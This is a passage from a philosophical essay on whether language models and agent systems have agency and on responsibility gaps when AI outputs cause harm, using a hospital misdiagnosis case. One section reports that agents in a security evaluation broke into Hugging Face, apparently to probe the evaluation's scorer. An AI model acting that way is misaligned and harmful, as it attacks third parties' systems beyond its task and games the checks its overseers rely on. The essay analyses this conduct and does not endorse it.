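| 2 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 8.8 |

After the first patient, the estimate for the scan is −0.5, because it reflects only the scan's own penalty. With the second, the error for the scan is −1 + 0.9 × 5 − (−0.5) = 4, which raises the estimate to 1.5. After the third, the estimate exceeds the 2 points for antibiotics. The reward for treating the clot has raised the estimate for the step that made treatment possible. The program now orders scans because of what they lead to, which makes it an agent on Butlin's account.

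Pretraining a language model resembles AlexNet's training in that the model's predictions don't affect what comes next, because the training text supplies each token. In reinforcement learning, however, each token the model samples becomes part of the context for later ones. Rewarding a long chain of reasoning for its final answer could therefore produce instrumental behaviour, because training can reinforce early steps that make a correct answer more likely. Rewarding a one-word diagnosis would not, since nothing follows the answer.

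Butlin discussed language models directly in a later paper, *The Agency in Language Agents*. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of university course slides, he treats a chatbot without fine-tuning as a borderline case of agency. He counts chatbots trained on human ratings as agents, with the reservation that the training usually rewards single replies rather than whole conversations. Such a chatbot may have learned to begin a reply in a way that helps the reply end well, but not to ask a question that would help it give better advice three turns later. His clearest case of agency is Reflexion, an agent system that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results in the next ones.

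This would establish a more demanding kind of minimal agency than a thermostat has, since a thermostat doesn't learn. This kind of agency depends on how a system came to behave as it does, so a model whose weights no longer change can still qualify, whether or not it wants anything.

### Beliefs and desires

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that some agent systems probably have beliefs and desires. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each of its 25 characters was an agent system with its own biography, goals and memory. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others and coordinated the event.

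Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply several theories of mind to the characters in such systems. If beliefs are internal sentences that affect behaviour, the characters have them, written in English in their memory files. The characters also seem to have beliefs and desires if that means having certain dispositions, or behaving in ways that an interpreter can make sense of. Functionalists can point to how a character's memories and goals together determine what it does.

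A marionette might also seem to have beliefs and desires. To exclude it, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that a thing has no mind if someone else's beliefs and desires about each of its actions explain those actions. A puppeteer decides every movement of the marionette, but no developer decided that a particular character in Smallville would be invited to the party. This condition also excludes companies, because employees decide what companies do. Christian List and Philip Pettit would presumably object, because they count organised groups as agents.

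Butlin agrees that the Smallville characters are agents but doubts that they have desires. He uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who has an inner state that makes him turn on every radio he finds. Radioman sees nothing good in doing so, and it serves none of his other concerns. This state works with his beliefs to produce action, yet it hardly seems to be a desire. Butlin therefore also requires that a desire play a part in practical reasoning and come from a process that tends to make a creature's desires fit together, for example by weakening those that lead to frustration.

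The characters fail the second requirement. Their designers set their goals, and when they "reflect", they revise their memories, not their goals. Being given a goal can't be the whole problem, because dogs didn't choose their hunger either. A more important difference is that a dog's wants change with experience. A dog would eventually stop scratching at a door that never opened, whereas the party planner's goal would stay in every prompt until somebody deleted it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that, unlike a compulsion, the goals of such systems already guide reasoning about means. This partly answers the comparison with Radioman, but it does not show that the goals can adjust to one another.

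Other work questions whether language models have beliefs. Millière and Buckner report that Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein accept that the models have internal representations but question whether these amount to beliefs, because the models' answers shift with wording. Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like state should be accurate, fit logically with other such states, be readable in the same way across topics, and guide the model's output. They conclude that current methods of measuring beliefs do not meet this standard.

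Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that models have beliefs and intentions because they answer questions, which nobody can do without beliefs and intentions. They hold that people reliably recognise when someone is answering a question, and that people recognise it in models too. But if answering requires beliefs and models turn out to have none, then models never answered questions in the full sense, and people were using the word loosely, as they do when they say that a search engine "answers" them.

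| Account | What it requires | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi | Successful behaviour that improves through learning | Minimal agency |
| Symons and Abumusab | A distinct participant that regulates its behaviour by norms | Minimal agency in social settings, in degrees |
| Butlin | Learning to choose outputs for what they lead to | Minimal agency with learned goals |
| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | An individual history that shapes actions and new goals | More than minimal agency, without requiring a mind |
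| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | States that work as beliefs and desires | Intentional agency |

None of these accounts would make a system a moral agent, since a dog plausibly meets all of them.

### The network, the character and the whole system

People who say that "the model" wants something may mean the trained network, the character it writes as, or the software system around it. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, 2023) recommends taking most everyday talk of this kind to be about the character. A chatbot that says it is sorry is producing what an apologetic assistant would say. The network can play many characters, and a prompt can switch it between them.

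They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, puts a series of yes-or-no questions to it, and then asks what the object was. If the user makes the software generate that last reply again, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A person playing honestly would have had one object in mind from the start. The network needed only to keep the possible objects consistent with the conversation. (A newer reasoning model might write down an object before the first question, but the object would then be fixed in its notes, not in its weights.)

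A chatbot's statement that it wants to help is therefore weak evidence about what the network is set up to do. But role play can have real effects. An agent system that plays a doctor and has access to the pharmacy can supply a patient with real antibiotics. Shanahan and his co-authors recognise this danger, and their view does not imply that a system playing a character with goals will be less persistent than one that has goals.

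Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think the Smallville characters fit their model inside the simulation, where each has its own history and plans. Park and colleagues compare the characters to animated Disney figures and say their behaviour does not imply genuine agency. The characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or embellished events, and it is unclear whether the design would work outside a small artificial town.

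Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, a paper urging people to stop treating agent systems as normal agents, argue that even the whole system is hard to pin down. In their view, an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, remain the same agent while it runs, remain recognisable from one run to the next, and not contradict itself too much. They list four features of language models that get in the way:

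- The network keeps no record from one call to the next.
- It can give different outputs to the same prompt.
- Small changes in wording can produce large changes in output.
- It deals with the world only through tokens.

They argue that memory, tools and planning software reduce these problems without removing them. A memory store is only more text for the model to read. Two systems can share a network and part of their memory, and an engineer can swap one memory store for another. It is therefore unclear how many agents there are and whether yesterday's agent is still running.

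Some of these features are stronger evidence against agency than others. The lack of memory is a problem for the network but not obviously for the system, since a man with severe amnesia can still pursue a goal by reading his notes. Dependence on tokens is not decisive either, since a doctor can act competently on a written laboratory report. Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem. If rephrasing an instruction without changing its meaning makes a system pursue something else, the supposed goal does not explain much of its behavior.

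Perrier and Bennett answer that people and companies also vary, but something else, such as a body or the law, holds them together. They offer no experiments on how often agent systems lose their identity, and they accept that the size of the problem is largely an empirical question. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle question the shared assumption behind the search for the right candidate, which is that agency is purely a property of an individual system. The hospital's software, staff and rules might produce a prescription together, though this doesn't settle what each part contributed.

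### Experiments on goals, preferences and planning

A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on small parts of a task to estimate what each could do. Then they gave the models the full task and compared the results with what those abilities should have made possible. The tasks involved gathering information, making a mental effort and carrying out plans.

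Suppose a model could build the tallest possible tower of blocks nine times out of ten by measuring each block several times, but it measures each block only once and succeeds six times out of ten. It has not used its full ability. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested fell short in this way. Each model's shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts that urged it to try harder made only a moderate difference.

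The consistency suggests that goal-directedness is a real property of a model rather than an accident of one test. A model that falls short may still have a goal, since people also fail to give tasks their full effort. However, the experimenters supplied the goals, so the results show how well models pursue a given goal, not whether they have goals of their own. Developers have since released much more capable models, which may score differently.

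Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that nobody had stated in the prompt. They repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or something happening in the world, and tested whether a single scale of value could account for the choices. The method gives each outcome x an average value μₓ and a spread σₓ², and treats the probability of choosing x over y as

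P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average value of 1, y has 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Choices that go round in a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fit no such scale. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices fitted better and that circles fell below 1% in the largest.

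This is evidence that models' stated preferences aren't just random, but it is weaker evidence that the models want anything. A model could also choose consistently because it reproduces rankings found in people's writing, or because it plays one consistent character. And choosing between descriptions of two outcomes doesn't show that a model would act to bring either one about.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the cultural preferences models express vary greatly with how the question is presented, and respond erratically to prompts meant to steer them. A model can be consistent within one format and inconsistent between formats, so the two findings are compatible. But a preference that holds only for one style of question is unlikely to be a desire, because a desire should also affect what the model does when no one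 asks about it.

Planning is easier to test without relying on a model's reports about itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it". The researchers found that before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit", two possible rhymes. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", even though that doesn't rhyme.

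The intervention makes this convincing because changing the planned word also changed the words leading up to it, which shows that the plan influenced them. The model produced one token at a time, but it chose the earlier tokens partly to reach a later one. A rhyme is a very small goal, though, and the finding doesn't show whether a model keeps a goal over a week of work.

Millière and Buckner mention similar results from games. Researchers found that a model trained on chess had learned to look several moves ahead, and others found look-ahead mechanisms in general language models playing text-based games. No one has found this in Othello-GPT, which keeps track of the board but may have learned which moves to make without looking ahead. Written plans are less reliable evidence, because the steps a reasoning model writes out can have little to do with whether its answer is right. Some models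 did better after training on nonsensical steps.

These experiments are evidence that some models do more than imitate people who have goals. These models represent a future result and select their outputs accordingly, which an agent system must do to adjust its behaviour towards a goal. The experiments don't show that the goals belong to a stable set of desires, and the findings on wording are evidence against this.

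### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

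The delay alone is good evidence of operational autonomy, since nobody at OpenAI could have directed steps that nobody there knew about. In 2024 the philosopher Leonard Dung rated language models low on efficacy, partly because they cannot interact with the physical world directly. The incident weakens that argument, because software can do damage without direct physical interaction if it can enter another company's computers.

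It is less clear whether the incident shows intentional agency. METR judged that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not by stealing the answers. If so, hundreds of agents took steps that served a common purpose their task did not call for, and it is natural to explain their behaviour by what they wanted. That may be enough for philosophers who think that having desires just means being explainable in this way. Butlin would also need to know whether the purpose came from a process that makes desires fit together, which a report on one attack cannot establish.

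People had set up an evaluation that measured success by a score, and the agents may have investigated the scorer to get a better score. The incident is therefore not evidence of self-governance. An experiment could test this explanation by giving the agents a full description of the scorer at the start, or by removing the score. If they then lost interest in the scorer, their interest was probably instrumental. If they kept investigating scorers in unrelated tasks and under differently worded instructions, the case that the goal was their own would be stronger.

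## Do opaque and unpredictable outputs leave nobody responsible?

Keshet's conclusion that responsibility stays with people depends on the unstated premise that somebody must be responsible whenever an output leads to harm. Without that premise, a wrong diagnosis could be like a storm that destroys a house although everyone took reasonable precautions. The storm is not a moral agent, but that does not mean a person is to blame for the damage.

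People would still be responsible even if models turned out to be agents, because people are often responsible for what other agents do. A dog that runs out of a garden and bites a child is acting on its own wants, but it is reasonable to blame an owner who left the gate open knowing that the dog bites. An employee is a moral agent, but a manager who orders him to drive a lorry with faulty brakes is also to blame if it crashes. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of an officer who arms a child soldier. If the child kills civilians, most people would hold the officer responsible.

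Whether or not language models have agency, a person is responsible for an output only if she meets the control and knowledge conditions. Philosophers were debating whether someone always meets them long before hospitals began using chatbots.

### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias begins *The responsibility gap* (2004) with ordinary machines. The manufacturer explains in the manual how the machine will behave, which gives the operator control over it. The operator is then responsible for the results as long as the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire unless the candle exploded.

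Matthias thinks that learning machines upset this arrangement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough knowledge of it and control over it.
2. Programmers do not write the rules that a learning machine follows. Training produces them, often as a mass of numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly.
3. Some machines go on learning in use, so their behaviour also depends on surroundings that the manufacturer cannot control. They learn by trial and error, which makes some mistakes unavoidable.
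4. An operator often cannot supervise the machine, because it works too fast or has information that she lacks.
5. In some cases, therefore, neither the manufacturer nor the operator has the knowledge and control that responsibility requires.

One of Matthias's examples is a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground, records how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. If it drives into a hole, the operator can say she gave no such command, and the programmer can say the learning method was sound and the vehicle relied on pictures it took after landing. In another example, a lift learns the traffic patterns of an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might be to blame for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as separate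 from blame for the executive's wait.

He wants people to find moral and legal ways to deal with the gap. He doesn't recommend giving up learning machines, since he thinks simpler ones could not do the same work.

Language models fit parts of this argument well. No programmer wrote a rule that made the diagnostic assistant rank pneumonia above a blood clot, and nobody can read such a rule off the weights. But the assistant's weights are fixed, so it does not learn from patients as the lift learns from passengers. This difference may not matter much. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points out that systems that don't learn can create gaps too, if enough people and machines interact in them. Sampling and the enormous variety of things people type also make a language model's outputs hard to predict.

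The claim about supervision fits an unattended agent system better than the assistant. Matthias discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. He considers whether a human expert could confirm every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but rejects this because the program is meant for places that have no expert. The hospital in the invented case does have an expert, and she read the diagnosis before anything happened to the patient. Matthias's argument would apply more strongly if the vendor had connected the assistant to the pharmacy and nobody read the diagnosis.

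### Explaining, predicting and checking an output

People who call language models black boxes may mean that nobody can explain how an output arose, that nobody could have predicted it, or that nobody can check it. These problems often occur together, but they don't have to. Nobody can predict the numbers a lottery machine will draw, even though it's easy to see how the machine works. A model might find two factors of a large number in a way that nobody can explain or predict, but anyone can check them by multiplying.

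The lack of an explanation is a weak excuse by itself. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) reports Alex London's argument that medicine was opaque long before AI. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, and experienced doctors often don't make clear what their judgements are based on. A hospital could similarly find out how often the assistant is wrong, and about which illnesses, without knowing why. Matthias himself observes that people cannot look into one another's heads either, and use examinations and tests instead.

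Unpredictability is a better excuse for the developer and the vendor, who are not present when the output appears, than for the doctor, who sees it before she acts. She needed to find out whether "pneumonia" was right, which a scan would have shown her even if she couldn't have predicted that the assistant would produce it. She would have a strong excuse only if she had no way to check the output, and even then she would need a reason for acting on it. A man who asks a chatbot at night whether he can take two medicines together may be unable to check the answer, but he can often wait until the pharmacy opens.

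Lang and colleagues describe a harder case. A radiologist thinks a tumour may be malignant, but an AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He may have disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Without the system, he would have acted on his own opinion, which was correct.

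Lang and colleagues argue that the radiologist should not bear all the blame, because he knew the system was more accurate than he was and may have had no way of resolving the disagreement. This would be convincing if he could only choose between the two opinions, but a biopsy would have given him independent evidence. Even if the system were right in 95% of such disagreements, one patient in twenty would have cancer, which may justify a biopsy even if the radiologist trusts the system more than himself. The excuse would be stronger if the only available test were dangerous.

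### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think "the responsibility gap" is several problems, because "responsibility" has several meanings. They distinguish four gaps, which the hospital case can illustrate.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | The doctor, the hospital and the vendor all have good excuses |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain her reasons to the people affected | The doctor cannot tell the patient why pneumonia seemed more likely than a clot |
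| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A state hospital cannot explain how a private vendor's software ranks patients for treatment |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | The vendor's engineers consider only speed and regard safety as the hospital's business |

Matthias's argument is mainly about culpability, and the other gaps often have more ordinary causes. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of American states that used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits. When the software failed, some contractors could not or would not say why. If a contractor knows the reason and keeps it secret, the state could close the gap by requiring an explanation in the contract, even if nobody understands neural networks any better.

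Unlike the other gaps, the active responsibility gap can give us someone to blame, because engineers who ignore a duty to prevent harm are usually at fault for ignoring it. It would leave nobody to blame only if the engineers could not have been expected to know their duty, which is hard to believe of people who build medical software.

Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, objects to putting all four under one name, because solving one can leave the others in place. Explaining how the assistant arrived at "pneumonia" would not make anyone blameworthy for that answer. This is a fair reason not to offer explainable AI as a general remedy. But the list still helps work out what an injured patient is missing, since he may care more about an explanation, or about the next patient, than about blame.

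Lang and colleagues describe a further gap, in correcting mistakes. In 2012 a New York hospital sent home a 12-year-old boy who died of sepsis soon afterwards. The hospital then required staff to complete extra checklists before discharging a patient, partly because it owed this to the boy and his family. Lang and colleagues argue that nobody can respond to a black box's error in this way, because nobody can determine what caused it. They overstate the difficulty. The hospital in the missed-clot case could require a scan for every breathless patient who has recently had surgery, whatever the assistant suggests. That would make the same harm less likely, even though it would not repair the model.

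### Promises and assertions by chatbots

Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that a chatbot can create a problem about responsibility without injuring anyone. Speech acts are things people do by speaking, such as asserting, ordering and promising. Someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sunday owes it to him to have a good reason for saying so. If she is wrong, she owes an apology or an excuse, normally to him and not to society at large. Chatbots produce sentences of the same form, including "I promise to be more careful". Löhr asks who, if anyone, owes the user something when such a sentence proves false.

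Several philosophers answer that a chatbot is a proxy that speaks for the people or company behind it. Philip Nickel calls it absurd to hold a computer system to its promises, and Green and Michel attribute a system's speech acts to the engineers who designed it. Löhr agrees that this view works for simple transactions. If a customer orders chocolate through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and receives socks, Amazon owes the customer the chocolate.

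Löhr denies that it works for a more advanced assistant he calls Alexa 2.0. The manual warns that the device needs about a year to learn its owner's habits. The owner asks it to turn on the oven at six o'clock, it replies "Ok, sure!", and he comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect and tell him that the device is still learning. Löhr concludes that neither Amazon nor its engineers broke their word to the owner. He thinks we must then either extend the concept of responsibility to some chatbots or admit that they don't really assert or promise anything. He prefers to extend the concept, because otherwise we would have no words for what chatbots do.

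The example depends heavily on the year of learning and the warning about it. A company that sells an assistant with fixed weights cannot tell a customer to be patient while it learns. It is also unclear that we would lack the words to describe what went wrong if chatbots made no promises. When a departure board shows the wrong platform, passengers can call the information false without believing that the board asserted anything, and they complain to the railway company. A company that designs a chatbot to produce "I promise" has chosen to encourage people to rely on the chatbot, and can be at fault for that choice even if it could not foresee the particular promise.

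Calling the chatbot responsible wouldn't give the user much either. Löhr quotes Butlin and Viebahn's argument that existing systems have no interests of their own, so losing credibility is not bad for them. An apology from such a system would do little for the person with the cold dinner.

Löhr is right that a company's responsibility for its product differs from a speaker's responsibility to a listener. In many professional uses, however, a person becomes the speaker. When the doctor tells her patient that he has pneumonia, she is asserting it herself, and she owes him a good reason for the claim even if a language model produced it first.

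### Tracing responsibility to an earlier decision

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* answers Matthias by considering what a person did before losing control. A driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car when it hit him, but she knew she might have a seizure and chose to drive. As in Keshet's example, it may make sense to blame her for getting into the car, even though it makes no sense to blame her for the seizure.

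The chapter applies this to commanders who deploy autonomous weapons and people who use self-driving cars. They cannot predict which accident will happen, or when, but the kinds of accident are limited, such as a weapon killing civilians or a car hitting a cyclist. Users who don't know this ought to, so their ignorance does not excuse them. On this view, the control condition requires control over the decision to use the system, not over everything it then does, and the knowledge condition requires knowledge of the kind of harm that might result. Because developers, hospitals and doctors all make such decisions, some philosophers think there is an abundance of responsible people rather than a shortage.

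People can calculate how confidently they can expect a kind of error to occur. If the assistant gives a wrong diagnosis in 5% of cases and its errors are independent, the probability that it is right in all of n cases is 0.95ⁿ, so the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Number of uses | Expected errors | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 14 | 0.7 | 51% |
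| 50 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 200 | 10 | 99.996% |

With a 5% chance of error for each patient, at least one error in 200 uses is almost certain, although nobody can say which patients will be affected. Real errors are not independent, since a model that misses one unusual clot may well miss the next. This clustering makes 200 cases without an error more likely than they would be if errors were independent. The expected number of errors is still ten, because clustering doesn't change the average.

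Most wrong diagnoses do no lasting damage. If one in fifty does, the chance of serious harm is 0.1% per use, about 18% over 200 uses, and more than 99% over 5,000. A large hospital or a vendor can therefore be nearly sure that someone will be seriously harmed, while a doctor who uses the assistant occasionally can reasonably expect that none of her patients will be.

Matthias anticipated this reply. He wrote in a footnote that a statistic about how well most lifts perform is not a guarantee against errors, and so does not help to settle who is responsible. He is right that the doctor could not have known from the 5% figure that this diagnosis was wrong. But the hospital adopted the assistant for thousands of patients, and it could be almost certain that some of the diagnoses would be wrong.

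The reply also depends on how broadly one describes a kind of harm. Matthias imagines that AIBO, Sony's robot dog, learns to gallop because this saves battery power, then runs into a child and injures him. Perhaps nobody foresaw the galloping, but a manufacturer can easily foresee that a moving toy might hit a child. Almost any harm is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough, and the knowledge condition would then be meaningless.

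It is reasonable to require that the description be specific enough to suggest a precaution. A doctor who knows only that the assistant is sometimes wrong has a reason for general caution but no particular test to order. If she knew that it often misses clots after surgery, she would have a reason to order a scan. If the vendor knew about that weakness and did not disclose it, the vendor would be at fault and the doctor would have a better excuse. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* accepts that there may be a responsibility gap where nobody could have foreseen the consequences, so it does not claim that tracing always finds someone responsible.

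Lang and colleagues doubt that tracing works this neatly in medicine. They discuss Ezio Di Nucci's view that people who delegate a task to an AI system keep responsibility for the result. On his view, if a hospital uses software to run a lottery for scarce treatment, its staff are as responsible for the outcome as if they had thrown darts at a board. Lang and colleagues reply that the radiologist did not delegate a task in this way, because he had to decide how much weight to give the system's opinion against his own. This makes his responsibility harder to assess, but it also means that he made a decision about this patient, which connects him to the harm without any need for tracing.

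### When the risk was reasonable

A hospital can foresee harm without being at fault for it. Suppose its doctors would misdiagnose 8% of patients without the assistant and 5% with it. Over 200 patients, the expected number of errors falls from 16 to 10. Suppose also that the hospital tested the assistant on patients like its own, told them about the risk and watched for problems. It could foresee the ten errors, but it would have expected six more without the assistant. If we trace responsibility for one of the ten, we reach the hospital's decision to use the assistant, which was the right decision.

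This is an important difference from the epileptic driver, at least if she could have taken a bus. She put the cyclist at risk for her own convenience. If she had been free of seizures for many years and her doctor had told her it was safe to drive, we would be much less inclined to blame her.

An improvement on average does not benefit everyone. Some of the ten patients might have received the right diagnosis without the assistant, as the radiologist's patient would have. Simpson and Müller, whose work on military robots Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, try to account for this. They compare AI failures to the collapse of a bridge whose engineers took every reasonable precaution. In their view, society must reduce the total risk and minimise the risk to each person involved, with a failure rate as low as technologically feasible. If it does both, they see no moral problem in some accidents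 having no culprit.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes an answer to the disputed question. Engineers have established what counts as reasonable care in building a bridge, but nobody has yet done so for AI. Lang and colleagues make a similar objection to borrowing standards from industry. A factory may be allowed to deliver batches in which 2.5% of the goods are defective, but it does not follow that a 2.5% rate of missed cancers is morally acceptable.

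These objections show that meeting an existing standard does not prove a risk was reasonable, but they don't show that every risk is unreasonable. They also do little to help a careless hospital, which cannot defend an assistant's failure rate as acceptable if nobody knows how often the assistant fails on patients like the hospital's. The less settled the standard of care is, the more reason a hospital has to run a trial before relying on the system.

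Disclosure has limits too. A warning in the vendor's contract informs the hospital, but the patient, who bears the risk, may never see it. Even if he agreed to let his doctor use an AI assistant, he presumably did not agree to let the doctor ignore a recent operation.

We therefore need to assess the hospital's decision to adopt the assistant separately from the doctor's decision to send the man home. The hospital's decision could be entirely reasonable even if the doctor was at fault for not ordering a scan, given the recent operation in the man's notes. The case would have to be different to be a plausible example of a responsibility gap. Suppose the man had not had a recent operation, his symptoms were typical of pneumonia, and a careful doctor would have accepted the diagnosis. Suppose also that the vendor had tested the assistant properly and disclosed its error rate, and that the hospital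 had good reason to use it.

### A gap or an accident?

Nobody seems to deserve blame in the altered case, but that alone does not make it a responsibility gap. Da Silva reports a definition by Köhler and co-authors, under which a gap exists when it seems fitting to hold someone accountable to a certain degree, but there is nobody whom it is fitting to hold accountable, either at all or to that degree. Someone who loses their house in a storm may want a culprit, but if everyone took reasonable care, it would be wrong to expect one. A gap also differs from the problem of many hands, in which several people may be responsible but it is hard to tell how responsible each of them is.

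Löhr reports an objection from Tigard and from Köhler and co-authors that many supposed responsibility gaps, including the one in the lift example, are better described as accidents. The altered hospital case also seems to be an accident. If a careful doctor working alone would have made the same mistake, the patient was unlucky, and the use of a language model does not create a responsibility gap.

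An apparent responsibility gap sometimes disappears when the facts become clearer. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, the first person to die in such a collision. Many philosophers treated her death as a standard example of a responsibility gap. The human driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The plea doesn't settle who was morally responsible, but it is a reason to be cautious about concluding from a short description that nobody was at fault.

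Himmelreich's definition, which Da Silva also discusses, allows for more genuine responsibility gaps. It requires that a minimal agent did something, that nobody is responsible for it, and that a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Storms don't create such gaps because they aren't minimal agents. So whether a system is an agent helps determine whether its error creates a gap, but does not settle whether some person is to blame.

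To apply the definition, imagine that the hospital had used a human consultant instead of the assistant. If she had made a mistake that any competent consultant might make, she would not have been to blame, so the assistant's error would not create a gap either. But AI systems can also make mistakes that would be careless in a person. Suppose an agent system that had always read blood tests correctly reversed two obvious results and cancelled a patient's treatment overnight, and thorough testing had given nobody a reason to expect this. A person who made the same mistake would have been negligent, but nobody is to blame for the system's error. This is a much better candidate for a gap than an ordinary misdiagnosis, but it is probably less common, because it can occur only when thorough testing has given no warning of the error.

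Other philosophers deny that technology creates such gaps. Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects the assumption that a gap exists, which underlies both the calls to ban AI systems and the proposals to bridge the gap. According to Da Silva, Tigard thinks other practices, such as giving reasons, can deal with some apparent gaps in accountability. Da Silva also reports that Königs calls gaps a "philosophical mirage" because the harm results from recklessness or malice by developers or users. That fits many cases, but it isn't true by definition, since a developer who tested the blood-test system thoroughly was neither reckless nor malicious.

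Even where a gap exists, it may do less damage than Matthias feared. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that blame serves mainly to prevent wrongs and to affirm the value of the victims, and that there are other ways of doing both. A programmer may be able to repair a faulty system, and a funeral honours the dead whether or not anyone is to blame for the death. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can always excuse themselves will take less care. This is a good reason to give them incentives to be careful, perhaps by making them liable, but it isn't evidence that they deserve blame.

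People can also take responsibility for harm without being at fault. Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that computing professionals must do this for the systems they design. Lang and colleagues want hospitals and developers to do the same, since they adopted opaque systems knowing that responsibility gaps would follow. An injured patient could then receive an apology and compensation. But Da Silva describes a difficulty that Kiener raised about company directors and commanders who accept blame because of their position. If they were already blameworthy, there was no gap to fill, and if they weren't, accepting blame cannot make them blameworthy. Even if nobody is blameworthy, taking responsibility may meet most of the patient's needs.

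Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps. Some choices wrong somebody whatever one decides, such as which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed, and letting a machine decide might spare a doctor the anguish. Di Nucci's darts example is a problem for this idea. The hospital would still have chosen to use the machine and the rule it applies, so the doctor might feel less anguish without anyone being less responsible.

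Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, considers the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap is difficulty identifying who is to blame, and a control misalignment occurs when control is not where it should be. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, had described a similar mismatch between the control an agent has and the control it morally ought to have.

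Neither of the proposal's new concepts describes exactly what the victim lacks when nobody is to blame, and those were the puzzling cases, not the ones in which we can't find out who is to blame. The proposal is still useful in practice, because a hospital can look for a control misalignment before anyone is harmed. If the vendor connected the assistant to the pharmacy and the doctor couldn't stop an order but was still responsible for her patients' prescriptions, the misalignment would exist from the first day. The hospital could correct it by having the software hold each order until she approved it.

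## How is responsibility divided among developers, deployers and users?

In the original hospital case, the doctor, the hospital and the vendor could each have acted to prevent the harm. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* points out that each party also lacks different knowledge. The developer never saw the patient. The doctor saw him but may not understand how the model produced its output, and the hospital bought a system it may lack the expertise to evaluate.

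### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for its results. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, one of the first to describe this difficulty, called it the problem of many hands. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing, where large teams build programs partly out of other people's work.

*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* distinguishes a backward-looking version of the problem, in which something has gone wrong and nobody knows who is responsible, from a forward-looking one, in which people need to act together to achieve something. Both can arise in the hospital. If nobody is assigned to check how well the assistant diagnoses surgical patients, the vendor and the hospital may each assume the other is doing it, and if a patient is later hurt, each can say it was the other's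 job.

*Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* proposes that six tasks, including validating the model, checking its outputs and detecting errors, each have a named owner before anyone uses the system. This would settle many arguments about who should have done what. But if an owner lacks the time, information or authority to do the task, the hospital has only chosen in advance who will take the blame. Some writers call the owner's position a moral crumple zone.

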